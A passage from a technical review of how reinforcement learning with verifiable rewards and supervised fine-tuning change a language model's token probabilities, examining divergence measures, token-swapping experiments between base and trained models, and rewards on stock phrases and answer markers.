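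Meng and colleagues chose this measure because it treats the two models symmetrically and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.693), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas a log ratio becomes infinite.

The drawback is that the divergence has no sign and does not depend on which token the model wrote. The invented cases below show the effect, and the first three reuse the earlier example of a plan and a stock opening.

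| Token written | Probability before and after training | Token reward (β = 1) | JS divergence at the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.588 | 0.102 |
| Plan B | 0.5 → 0.1 | −1.609 | 0.102 |
| Stock opening | 0.2 → 0.95 | +1.558 | 0.332 |
| Neutral word, while two rival words trade probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Wrong digit | 0.02 → 0.005 | −1.386 | 0.002 |

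Plans A and B are alternatives at the same position, so they have the same divergence even though their rewards have opposite signs. The neutral word gets no reward, but the divergence at its position is almost twice that at the plan position. The wrong digit has a large negative reward, but the divergence at its position is close to zero because neither model is likely to write it. Meng and colleagues count a position as high-divergence if its divergence is above 0.1, and the plan position is only just above that threshold.

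The sampling settings also affect the measure. At each position, the sampling program kept only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reached 0.7, and drew from those. Meng and colleagues computed most divergences on these shortened lists, which can hide a change between models. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.95, each list contains only that token and the divergence is zero. The cut-off can also exaggerate a change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.69 under the base model and 0.71 under the trained model. Only the base model's list includes the second token, so the divergence is 0.12, compared with 0.0002 on the full probabilities. Meng and colleagues repeated the main measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found that few positions change,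 but some individual high-divergence positions may come from the cut-off.

### Few positions change much

Divergence is near zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions, and in smaller Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B.

They attribute the difference between the recipes to how tightly each one restrains the model. DAPO has no KL penalty, and it keeps encouraging increases in a token's probability up to a higher limit in each round of updates. To isolate the effect of the higher limit, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, using limits of 28% and the more usual 20%. With the 20% limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest divergences were larger.

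The theory also predicts less about DAPO's log ratios because DAPO has no KL penalty. Without one, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, so optimality doesn't determine where the log ratios should be large. That depends on the path training took from the base model.

Reinforcement learning does not always leave most positions largely unchanged, either. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same threshold of 0.1 to solutions of 30 hard problems, each solved by the base model at most twice in eight attempts. GRPO, the method behind SimpleRL, stayed close to the base model at most positions. RLRT, which reverses the signal from a teacher model during RLVR, produced far more high-divergence positions.

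JS divergence exaggerates the contrast between changed and unchanged positions, so the few changed positions may not hold nearly all the reward mass. When two models differ only slightly, the divergence is about one eighth of the average squared log ratio, so log ratios of about 0.05 give a divergence of only 0.0003. Reward mass adds up the sizes of the rewards without squaring them, so small rewards count for relatively more. Suppose the rewards average 0.5 in size at changed positions and 0.01 elsewhere. The changed positions then hold 91% of the mass if they make up 17% of the solution, but only 51% if they make up 2%, with the rest spread thinly over the other positions.

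*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, measures the log ratio itself, using the same DAPO model and two other pairs of base and trained models. Most log ratios are near zero in all three pairs, which supports the finding of sparse change. The rest form a positive tail on text by the trained models and a negative tail on text by the base models, as the theory predicts from the KL divergence. The histograms of KL divergence and entropy look almost the same for both kinds of text, so neither measure shows which model favoured the tokens.

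### Beginnings, endings and uncertain choices

Average divergence is highest at the start of a solution, falls in the middle and rises modestly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to the first choices of approach, and the later rise to changes in how the model formats its answer and when it stops. They also found both peaks when they measured distance in tokens from the beginning and from the answer, so the pattern does not depend on rescaling solutions to a common length. Individual solutions vary widely, and high divergence can occur at any point.

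An early peak fits the theory, because the choice of method can change the chance of success more than most later tokens do. But solutions also begin with stock openings, and position alone can't show whether the peak comes from those or from the choice of method. The rise at the end is also ambiguous. If the checking program reads only answers inside a box, a correct solution without the box gets no reward. The tokens that open the box are then surface markers that also change the chance of a reward, so even an ideal RLVR model would give them a nonzero log ratio.

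Meng and colleagues also compared divergence with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Positions that barely changed mostly had low entropy, meaning the base model was already confident there. After SimpleRL, the high-divergence positions were mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain. After DAPO, they covered a wide range of entropies, so training had also overturned some confident predictions.

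*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares several model families and training algorithms, describes the changes as rare, conservative and concentrated where the model is unsure which branch of reasoning to take. The SimpleRL results fit that description better than the DAPO results do. The exceptions matter because their implicit rewards can be very large. If a token's probability rises from 0.03 in the base model to 0.8 in the trained model, its reward is +3.283, more than five times that of plan A.

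### Function words, reasoning terms and numerals

To see which tokens change, Meng and colleagues made word clouds from the DAPO model's solutions, sizing each token by its frequency. At high-divergence positions, the model had often written function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations. Where the divergence was below 0.01, numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions were most common.

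Such a cloud can be misleading for common words like "the", which is among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions even though the great majority of its occurrences show little divergence. In an invented example, "the" occurs 10,000 times and 3% of those positions have high divergence, while "alternatively" occurs 100 times and 60% do. The cloud would then include 300 cases of "the" and 60 of "alternatively", although a given "alternatively" is 20 times as likely to be at a high-divergence position. Even at such a position, "the" may be like the neutral word in the table above, where the probabilities of other candidate tokens changed instead.

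Meng and colleagues conclude that a token's identity doesn't determine how much training affects it, and that its role in the solution probably matters more. Reward mass summed by word class is similarly hard to interpret, because a large total for function words could come from a few important choices or from many small changes in wording.

Numerals diverge little, which seems to conflict with the earlier resampling experiments, where numbers and operators made up about half of the critical tokens in failed solutions. The ceiling on positive rewards explains much of the conflict, since the base model already assigns most correct digits a probability near 1.

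Training also pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The companion paper shows that, in a DAPO update, the total push on the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the token written. So if two tokens occur in solutions with the same grade, one with a probability of 0.2 receives 80 times the push of one with a probability of 0.99. Unlikely tokens are rare in the sampled text, but they accounted for most of the total push in the training step the researchers examined.

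The ceiling applies only to positive rewards. A wrong digit could still receive a heavy penalty, as in the last row of the table, without raising the average divergence at numerals. If both models give the right digit a probability above 0.7, the shortened lists leave out the wrong digit and the divergence is exactly zero. The word clouds also combine right and wrong solutions. They therefore show only that numerals probably receive little of the positive reward in ordinary text, not that implicit rewards fail to penalize arithmetic mistakes.

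When Huang, Meng and colleagues listed the 100 tokens with the highest log ratios for each model, they found words for actions, such as "combine", "break" and "simplify", and transitions such as "wait", "think" and "step". They take this as evidence that the models had learned to reason more effectively. Tokens with high log ratios had low probabilities under the base model and still had relatively low ones after training. The low base probabilities are partly a mathematical consequence of the measure, since a probability can't exceed 1 and a token that was already likely has little room to rise. The list can't show whether a particular "wait" begins a useful correction or merely delays the next step.

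### Mostly the base model's own candidates

At high-divergence positions, the trained model's first choice was usually a token that the base model already ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions after DAPO and over 90% after SimpleRL. At about 30% of these positions, both models had the same first choice, but training had changed its probability, for example from 0.5 to 0.9.

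However, a high rank doesn't guarantee a high probability. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, its second choice can have at most 0.02, so the reward for the second choice can reach at least 3.912. Meng and colleagues therefore also checked the probabilities. After DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's first choices at high-divergence positions had a base probability below 0.01, and after SimpleRL almost none did.

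They describe RLVR as selecting among plausible tokens more than inventing new ones, but note that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter for accuracy. Those promotions can also account for a disproportionate share of the reward. If 5% of the tokens at high-divergence positions had rewards of about 4 and the rest averaged 0.5 in magnitude, the 5% would account for about 30% of the total reward magnitude there. They test whether the changed positions affect accuracy by swapping one model's tokens into the other's solutions.

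### After imitation, the shifts are broader

For the comparison with imitation, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B in five passes over 42,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe this dataset in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025). Other reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions, and Zhao and colleagues verified them. The expert being imitated was therefore another language model with its own writing habits.

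On AIME 2024, SFT produced many more high-divergence positions than DAPO, and the divergences were larger. Divergence was elevated throughout the response, with an additional peak near the start. The SFT model's most likely tokens also overlapped less with the base model's. More of its preferred tokens came from outside the base model's top three, and more had a low base probability. Tokens with a low base probability can receive the largest positive rewards, so SFT creates more opportunities for such rewards.

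SFT's high-divergence positions were also more concentrated than DAPO's where the base model was uncertain, and at these positions the tuned model was much more certain than the base model. This would be expected if SFT had settled choices that the base model had left open. Some may be choices of method, but many could be between equivalent phrases, like the stock opening in the table of invented cases.

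Meng and colleagues caution that the base model may be more uncertain on text generated by the SFT model. Each tuned model was compared with the base model on solutions the tuned model generated, so the SFT and DAPO results come from different texts. The two tuned models also learned from different material, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of imitation from the effect of DeepSeek-R1's style.

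Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, controlled the material more closely by training Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. They rewarded correct answers in reinforcement learning, and for SFT they used solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. The next table compares the reinforcement-learning model with the SFT model trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without an extended thinking stage.

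| Measure | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model on MATH-500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence from the base model on IFEval, a test of following instructions | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (base model 60.4%) | 77.2% | 87.8% |

On the mathematics problems, SFT moved the model more than four times as far as reinforcement learning but improved its accuracy by less, so much of that movement probably did little for correctness. If the KL divergence is averaged over the tuned model's own text, it equals the average token reward at β = 1. The SFT model's reward mass per token is then at least 0.372, because the average absolute reward can't be smaller than the average reward.

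Huan and colleagues also list the tokens whose rank changed in one short word problem. Reinforcement learning changed 15, including "define", "add" and "number". SFT changed 390, including "equations" and "solve" but also many cases of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". These are raw counts, and a longer solution has more tokens that can change. However, "Wait" and "Hmm" are also among the SFT model's changed tokens when it writes a resignation email, which suggests that it learned them partly as a general habit.

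The training signals help explain the difference. Suppose DAPO samples 16 solutions to a problem, of which four are right. Each right solution gets a weight of +1.732 and each wrong one −0.577, so the weights sum to zero. If all 16 begin with the same stock phrase, their effects on that phrase's probability cancel. SFT has no wrong solutions with negative weights, so it raises the probability of every phrase the expert uses, including those that have nothing to do with the answer.

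For a demonstration-tuned model with its base model as the reference, the reward mass should therefore cover much more of the solution than after RLVR, with a substantial share on the expert's wording. Neither comparison measures that share, because Meng and colleagues report divergences for whole positions, and Huan and colleagues report average divergences and changes in rank. To measure it, researchers would have to sum the absolute log ratios by token class and score right and wrong solutions separately. The result might differ for a model that learned from short human solutions, which contain fewer expressions like "Hmm".

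Using a half-trained reference model could change the distribution again. Meng and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through DAPO training, measuring each checkpoint on text generated by the final model. The overlap between each checkpoint's high-divergence positions and the final set grew gradually, then rose sharply near the end. The rise is partly automatic, because the last checkpoint matches itself perfectly, but it suggests that many positions crossed the threshold late. With a checkpoint from halfway through that run as the reference, much of the change would still be visible in the log ratio. In SFT, the model may learn stock phrases early, and a halfway reference would then remove much of their reward.

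## Swapping tokens between the base and the trained model

Even a large change in next-token probabilities may not affect the answer. To test whether it does, researchers generate a solution with two models, one producing most of the text and the other supplying the next token wherever a measure of the difference between them passes a threshold. If accuracy then moves from the first model's level to the second's, the swapped tokens are together enough to produce the difference in accuracy. The earlier experiments on critical tokens also forced a different token into a solution, but only one, taken from the same model.

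### Cross-sampling in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* calls this method cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, generates the tokens by default. At each position, Meng and colleagues compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and those of an RLVR model. If the divergence is above the threshold, the RLVR model supplies the token instead. Both models then continue from the extended text. In the reverse direction, the RLVR model generates the tokens by default, and the base model supplies them at high-divergence positions.

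In other runs, swapping stops after a fixed number of swaps and the main model finishes alone, to test how accuracy depends on the number of swaps. The table shows how many swaps brought accuracy to about the other model's level, counting only those that changed the token.

| Problems | RLVR model | Direction of swaps | Changed tokens per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
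|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR tokens into base solutions | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base tokens into RLVR solutions | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR tokens into base solutions | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base tokens into RLVR solutions | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR tokens into base solutions | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
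| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base tokens into RLVR solutions | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR tokens into base solutions | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base tokens into RLVR solutions | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, swapping 38 SimpleRL tokens into the base model's solutions triples its accuracy, and swapping 29 base-model tokens into SimpleRL's solutions removes the gain. DAPO needs more swaps, partly because its solutions are longer. Its 280 swaps are 7.8% of a solution's tokens, which implies a length of about 3,600 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for SimpleRL. The thresholds also range from 0.03 to 0.1 across the rows, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much each recipe changed the base model.

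Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps and fell almost as steadily with swaps in the reverse direction. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Meng and colleagues infer that the gains are spread over many decisions. However, each curve averages 960 solutions (32 for each of 30 problems), and such an average would look smooth even if every solution depended on a single swap. For example, if each solution contained 38 swaps and exactly one, equally likely to be any of them, decided the outcome, average accuracy would climb in a straight line.

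Curves for individual problems are less regular. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* shows that on some problems accuracy stays at zero however many tokens the RLVR model supplies. On a few others, it falls at first and then rises. After inspecting some of these cases, Huang, Meng and colleagues suggest that the first swaps can introduce tokens that the base model cannot properly continue from. Some of the accuracy loss in reverse cross-sampling could have a similar cause, since switching between models can make a solution less coherent whether or not the replaced token was an important step.

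### The log ratio as a filter

Huang, Meng and colleagues use the log ratio instead of the divergence to choose which tokens to replace. They worked with the DAPO model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and UniReason-14B, all trained with RLVR, and their base models.

They see the opposite tails in their histograms, positive on the trained models' text and negative on the base models', as evidence that the log ratio captures a direction that divergence and entropy miss. The log ratio does capture this direction, but the tails follow from its definition. At any given position, tokens with a log ratio of d are e^d times as likely under the trained model as under the base model, or 7.4 times as likely for a log ratio of 2. Any two models that differ would therefore produce such tails, even if one had learned only new stock phrases. The vertical axis is also logarithmic, which makes the tails look fuller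 than they are.

Their replacement experiment is more informative. At each position, the program draws a token from the base model, then applies a rule to decide whether to replace it with a token drawn from the RLVR model. They compared several rules:

| Measure | Condition for replacing the base model's token |
|---|---|
| Log ratio | The token's log ratio is below a negative threshold |
| KL divergence | The average of the KL divergences in both directions is above a threshold |
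| Entropy | The base model's entropy at the position is above a threshold |
| Random | A random number is below a fixed rate |

The first rule filters tokens by their implicit reward, because under an optimal RLVR model a negative value means that the token lowers the chance of success. With a threshold of −0.5, the rule rejects every token whose probability is at least 39% lower under the trained model than under the base model.

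On AIME 2024, replacing between 5% and 30% of the tokens was enough to reach the RLVR model's accuracy with each of the first three rules. Selecting tokens by log ratio required the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. For the DAPO model, the order stayed the same with other versions of divergence and entropy. Replacing 8.8% of tokens by log ratio gave 52.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the DAPO model. These accuracies are higher than in the cross-sampling experiment, probably because solutions could run to 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

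The comparison favours the log ratio in one respect, because its rule checks the token that the base model drew, while the divergence and entropy rules check only the position. In the earlier plan example, training raised the probability of plan A from 0.5 to 0.9. A divergence rule that flags this position always replaces the base model's token with one drawn from the trained model, even when the base model has already drawn plan A, so the solution uses plan A 90% of the time. The log-ratio rule replaces only plan B, so it makes half as many replacements and the solution uses plan A 95% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9).

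In the cross-sampling experiment with DAPO on AIME 2024, the RLVR model supplied 410 tokens per solution, but 130 of them were the same as the base model's. Part of the log ratio's efficiency may therefore come from how the tokens are counted. A comparison that counted only changed tokens would show more clearly how much better the log ratio is at finding important tokens.

The example also shows that the log-ratio rule can go beyond the trained model, which uses plan A only 90% of the time. Huang, Meng and colleagues do this deliberately in a second experiment. They draw the replacement tokens from a distribution with log probabilities

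(1 + γ) · log π − γ · log π_ref + constant

This is the contrastive score that Lin and colleagues used to find critical tokens, with the base model in place of the model trained on wrong solutions. With γ at 0.05 or 0.1, the best settings beat the three RLVR models by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points on AIME 2024. These gains could be chance, because the settings were the best of ten tried on the same 30 problems. With ordinary replacement in Open-Reasoner-Zero, raising the replacement rate from 10.8% to 12.7% lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which suggests how noisy the scores are. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, the best settings beat ordinary replacement by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This makes chance alone a less likely explanation, although the settings were again the best of several.

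### Why confident choices barely change

Huang, Meng and colleagues attribute the sparse changes to the way training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. Suppose the model wrote token k. The update then pushes the logit of each token j, the raw score behind its probability, by an amount proportional to

w · (1 − π(k)) if j is the written token, and −w · π(j) if it is any other token

The weight w depends mainly on the grade of the whole solution. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − π(k), so the total size of the push is 2·|w|·(1 − π(k)). The formula doesn't cover tokens at the update limit, which receive no push. In this account, the improbable tokens that receive the largest pushes end up with the highest log ratios.

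However, the model seldom writes improbable tokens, so the average push also depends on how often it writes them. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average push is the size of the weight times 4p(1 − p). This factor is 0.04 at p = 0.99 and 1 at p = 0.5, so the average push is greatest where the model is most uncertain. This is consistent with the results after SimpleRL, where most high-divergence positions were ones where the base model was uncertain.

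The formula does not show which uncertain choices training will change, because the updates from correct and incorrect solutions can cancel out, as they do for stock phrases that appear in both.

SFT also follows this formula, with w = 1 and the expert's tokens in place of the model's own. Yet SFT changes far more positions, so the factor 1 − π cannot by itself explain why RLVR changes so few. The source of the text must also matter, because a model writing its own training solutions rarely produces tokens it considers unlikely, while an expert with a different style often uses tokens the model considers unlikely.

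To test whether improbable tokens matter for learning, Huang, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO while excluding them from its training solutions. They used the same kind of probability cut-off as when sampling solutions to AIME problems. Even a mild cut-off of 0.95 lowered the final accuracy substantially, and stricter cut-offs lowered it further. They conclude that RLVR needs these tokens. But the filter also narrows the range of solutions that the model tries, which could explain the result even if the individual tokens play no special role.

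### Success partly by construction

Swapping tokens where two models differ most makes the mixture more like the model that supplies them. As the threshold for swapping approaches zero, the mixture becomes that model, so its accuracy must eventually match that model's. The only thing to learn from experiments is how many swaps this takes.

Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for a rule that swaps tokens wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold ε. They show that the KL divergence between the distributions of whole solutions from the mixture and from the model that supplies the tokens is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped tokens. This bound is very loose at realistic thresholds. With ε = 0.03 and 900 unswapped tokens, it is 27, which would allow solutions that the trained model almost never writes. The divergence at unswapped positions is usually far below the threshold,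 so the actual divergence between whole solutions should be much smaller. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee that 38 tokens will be enough, though the experiments do show that differences are sparse.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* had both models always choose their most likely token, and replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two differed. On MATH-500, this replaced about 1% to 4% of tokens, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly for all four pairs of models. The paper treats the match as proof that these tokens cause the gain, but the result was practically certain in advance. Every token in the mixed solution is the one the trained model would have chosen, so the solution is essentially the trained model's own. The test mainly measures how rarely the two models' first choices differ.

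In a second test in the same paper, the trained model supplied the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. This left some disagreements in place, so success was not guaranteed. The trained model supplied 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The method matched the trained model's performance for one pair of models, came close for another, and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. Many of the important positions are evidently ones where the base model is uncertain.

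Random swaps are a weaker control than they seem, because most positions have almost the same probabilities in both models and swapping tokens there changes little. Random swaps at 10% of positions would also reach only about 10% of the high-divergence positions. Accuracy changes slowly as random swaps are added, which confirms that the differences are sparse. A better control would swap tokens at a random half of the high-divergence positions. If accuracy rose almost as much as it does when all of them are swapped, many of the swaps would be unnecessary.

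### Interchangeable words and a useful opening

Many swapped tokens don't look like reasoning steps. Meng and colleagues note that the base model's replacements in reverse cross-sampling are mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often consider the two tokens interchangeable. They suggest that even an apparently equivalent word can lead the model into a different continuation. It is also possible that many of these swaps have no effect and only occur alongside the few that do. Swapping all the tokens together can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require swapping a single token and sampling completions with and without the swap, as in the experiments on critical tokens.

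In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one such word separately from the rest. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. The trained model supplied its first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions, and the base model sampled all the other tokens. Every mixed solution began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore also forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and continue without help. In another version, the base model began the same way but used its own first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed.

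| Solutions written by | Accuracy | Share of the RLVR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

"Alright" is a surface marker in form, since it contains no mathematics. But if it raises the chance of success, it should in theory receive a positive implicit reward. Perhaps it leads the base model to imitate a more careful solution. The size of its effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave a success rate of only 11.6%, and repeated evaluations of the unaltered base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

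The trained model's own choices add 3.7 percentage points beyond the gains from the opening and from taking the most likely token, so the mixture does not succeed through its first word alone. But in 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had always failed, about three-quarters of the 9,099 changed tokens were ordinary differences in wording. Each solution contains about 240 changed tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them it needed. A token also isn't useful everywhere, since a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

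With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points for this advantage. The swaps preserved some of the base model's variety rather than fully reproducing the trained model's behaviour.

### Thirty problems a year

AIME has only 30 problems a year, and writing 32 solutions to each does not add problems. An increase from 8.2% to 25% on AIME 2024 equals solving five more problems in every attempt. The large effects of cross-sampling are convincing because they recur with two recipes, in both directions and on two years' problems, but the exact number of swaps is much less certain.

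Zhang and colleagues estimate that swaps recover 90.5% of the gain, but even with 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.0% to 108.6%. Small differences on a single year's competition are even harder to interpret. On AIME 2025, Meng and colleagues' mixture scored above 14%, while SimpleRL scored 12.7%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may avoid some of SimpleRL's failures. But when Zhang and colleagues evaluated one trained model six times on the same competition, its accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%, so a lead of just over one point could easily be chance.

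Log ratio, divergence and entropy rank in the same order for all three pairs of models, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance. However, all three comparisons use the same 30 problems, and two share a base model.

### Demonstration-tuned models

All of these experiments used RLVR models, and their results may not carry over to models trained on demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT changes probabilities at many more positions, so it might take far more swaps to recover the tuned model's accuracy. For example, if the tuned model had to supply a third of the tokens, the experiment would no longer isolate a few decisions.

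The base model may also have more trouble continuing from the swapped tokens, because a demonstration-tuned model more often prefers tokens to which the base model gave low probability. Swapping in only a few of them could start an argument that the base model can't finish.

The log-ratio rule could also replace tokens that differ only in style. In the earlier example, SFT raised the probability of "Therefore" from 0.2 to 0.95. If "So" was the only alternative, its probability fell from 0.8 to 0.05, a log ratio of −2.773. The probability of the worse plan fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a log ratio of only −1.609. With a threshold of −2, the rule would replace "So" and keep the worse plan. RLVR is less likely to cause this problem because its upward and downward updates to shared phrases cancel out.

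Swapping enough tokens would recover a demonstration-tuned model's accuracy too, whether or not style contributed to that accuracy. A more useful experiment would separate the high-divergence positions into surface markers and other tokens, then swap each group separately. If the other tokens alone recovered nearly all the gain, most of the reward on surface markers would reflect the expert's style. If the markers alone recovered much of it, as "Alright" seems to do for Qwen3-4B, part of their reward would be justified, even though they carry no information about the problem.

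## Formatting, hedges, stock phrases and answer phrases

The earliest measurements of the size of the rewards on surface markers come from chat models, which developers tune to answer ordinary requests.

### Openings and disclaimers in chat models

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared three tuned models of about 7 billion parameters with their base models, Llama-2 and Mistral. Llama-2-Chat was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were trained with SFT only. Each tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. The researchers then ran its base model over each answer and recorded how highly the base model ranked every token.

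The base model ranked 77.7% of Llama-2-Chat's tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. In an answer whose key word is "Chihuahua", the tokens it ranked first included that name and the dog's weight and length. The tokens it ranked below third were mostly openings, connectives, disclaimers and refusals, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the first part of "Remember". These low-ranked tokens were about as rare in the two model pairs that used SFT alone, and included many of the same words.

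Ranks are only a rough guide to log ratios, because training can greatly change a token's probability without changing its rank. The answers also contain little step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not hold for chains of thought.

Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the models fell as the answers went on, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's tokens kept rising, in places to nearly 1. Part of the reason must be that the base model's predictions are conditioned on the tuned model's text, so after several sentences in an assistant's style it can predict more of the same. In the earlier example, SFT raised the probability of "Therefore" from 0.2 to 0.95, for a reward of +1.558. If the word has already opened several steps and the base model now gives it 0.7, the same tuned probability of 0.95 yields a reward of only +0.305. A stock phrase may therefore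 get most of its reward the first few times it occurs.

In a second experiment, untuned models received a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their tuned versions in the evaluation. The same method could help measure rewards. If the reference model were given a few solutions in the expert's style before scoring, much of the reward for that style should disappear, and the remaining reward would be easier to interpret.

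### The set-up of an equation and its result

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used log ratios to steer a model that they had not tuned. They took a small tuned model and its untuned version, subtracted their logits at every position, and added the difference to the logits of a larger untuned model. Logits differ from log probabilities only by an amount that is the same for every token at a position, so the method amounts to

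new probability ∝ probability under the large model · exp(log ratio under the small pair)

Steering Llama-2-13B with the log ratios between Llama-2-7B and its chat version raised its GSM8K accuracy from 6.6% to 26.4%. The 7B chat model scored 23.0% alone, and the 13B chat model scored 32.4%. The small pair's log ratios thus carry much of what chat tuning adds on these problems, whether that is better reasoning or just the habit of writing out the steps. On one word problem, the untuned model answered only "$16", while the steered model wrote a full solution.

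To see where the steering acted, Liu and colleagues took the steered model's most probable token at each position and measured how much its probability had risen. In the equations of the GSM8K solutions, the average rise was 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. They conclude that tuning contributes more to setting up a step than to stating its result.

This fits the ceiling on rewards, since a base model is already very likely to give the right answer after "40 × 10 =". But the left side of an equation also involves choices about presentation, such as the order of the numbers and whether to write the equation at all. The steered solution to the word problem begins with "16 × 1 = 16", a step that doesn't help solve it. The measure also subtracts probabilities, not their logarithms, so it doesn't show how large the log ratios were.

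On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the words with the largest rises were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". Liu and colleagues call these changes stylistic, and most of the words belong to stock phrases. But "There" typically began "There is no scientific", "common" appeared in "is a common myth", and "provide" followed "I cannot". These phrases commit the model to rejecting a false premise or declining to answer. With the steering, the 13-billion-parameter model's share of truthful answers rose from 56.9% to 90.5%, so some of the stock phrases probably determined whether an answer was true.

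### A marker for the final answer

Answer phrases can receive especially large rewards, because the demonstrations may use a format that the base model almost never produces. GSM8K's training solutions have four hash symbols before the final answer and angle brackets around the intermediate calculations. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these solutions and used the fine-tuned model's log ratios to steer larger models. More than 99.7% of the steered solutions gave their answer after the four hash symbols, although the larger models had never trained on that format.

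Suppose the large model gives the hash symbols a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary word 0.9. For the symbols to become more likely than the word, their log ratio must exceed the word's by more than log 900, or 6.80. The better plan in the earlier example had a reward of only +0.588. If a 100-token solution contained a marker with a reward of 6, and the other tokens' rewards averaged 0.1 in absolute value, the marker would account for about 38% of the reward mass.

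A model has usually finished the calculation by the time it writes this marker, so the marker can affect whether a checking program finds the result, as a missing box can, but not whether the result is right. For a demonstration-tuned model, the log ratio would be just as large if no program read the answer, because SFT raises the marker's probability just because it appears in the demonstrations.

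The 13-billion-parameter model solved 43.9% of the problems when steered with the task-specific log ratios, compared with 26.4% with the general chat pair, so the task-specific ratios evidently reflect more than formatting. The marker would still be prominent in an average over all tokens.

### "Wait" against numerals in self-distillation

More recent evidence comes from self-distillation, where a language model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the student sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher has the same weights at the start of training but also sees a reference solution. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's on the text the student wrote.

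One version of OPSD rewards each token the student writes with

log p(token given the problem, the reference solution and the text so far) − log p(token given the problem and the text so far)

This has the form of an implicit token reward, with the teacher as the tuned model and the student as the reference model. At the start, the two differ only in their input, so the reward measures how adding the solution to the input changes each token's probability.

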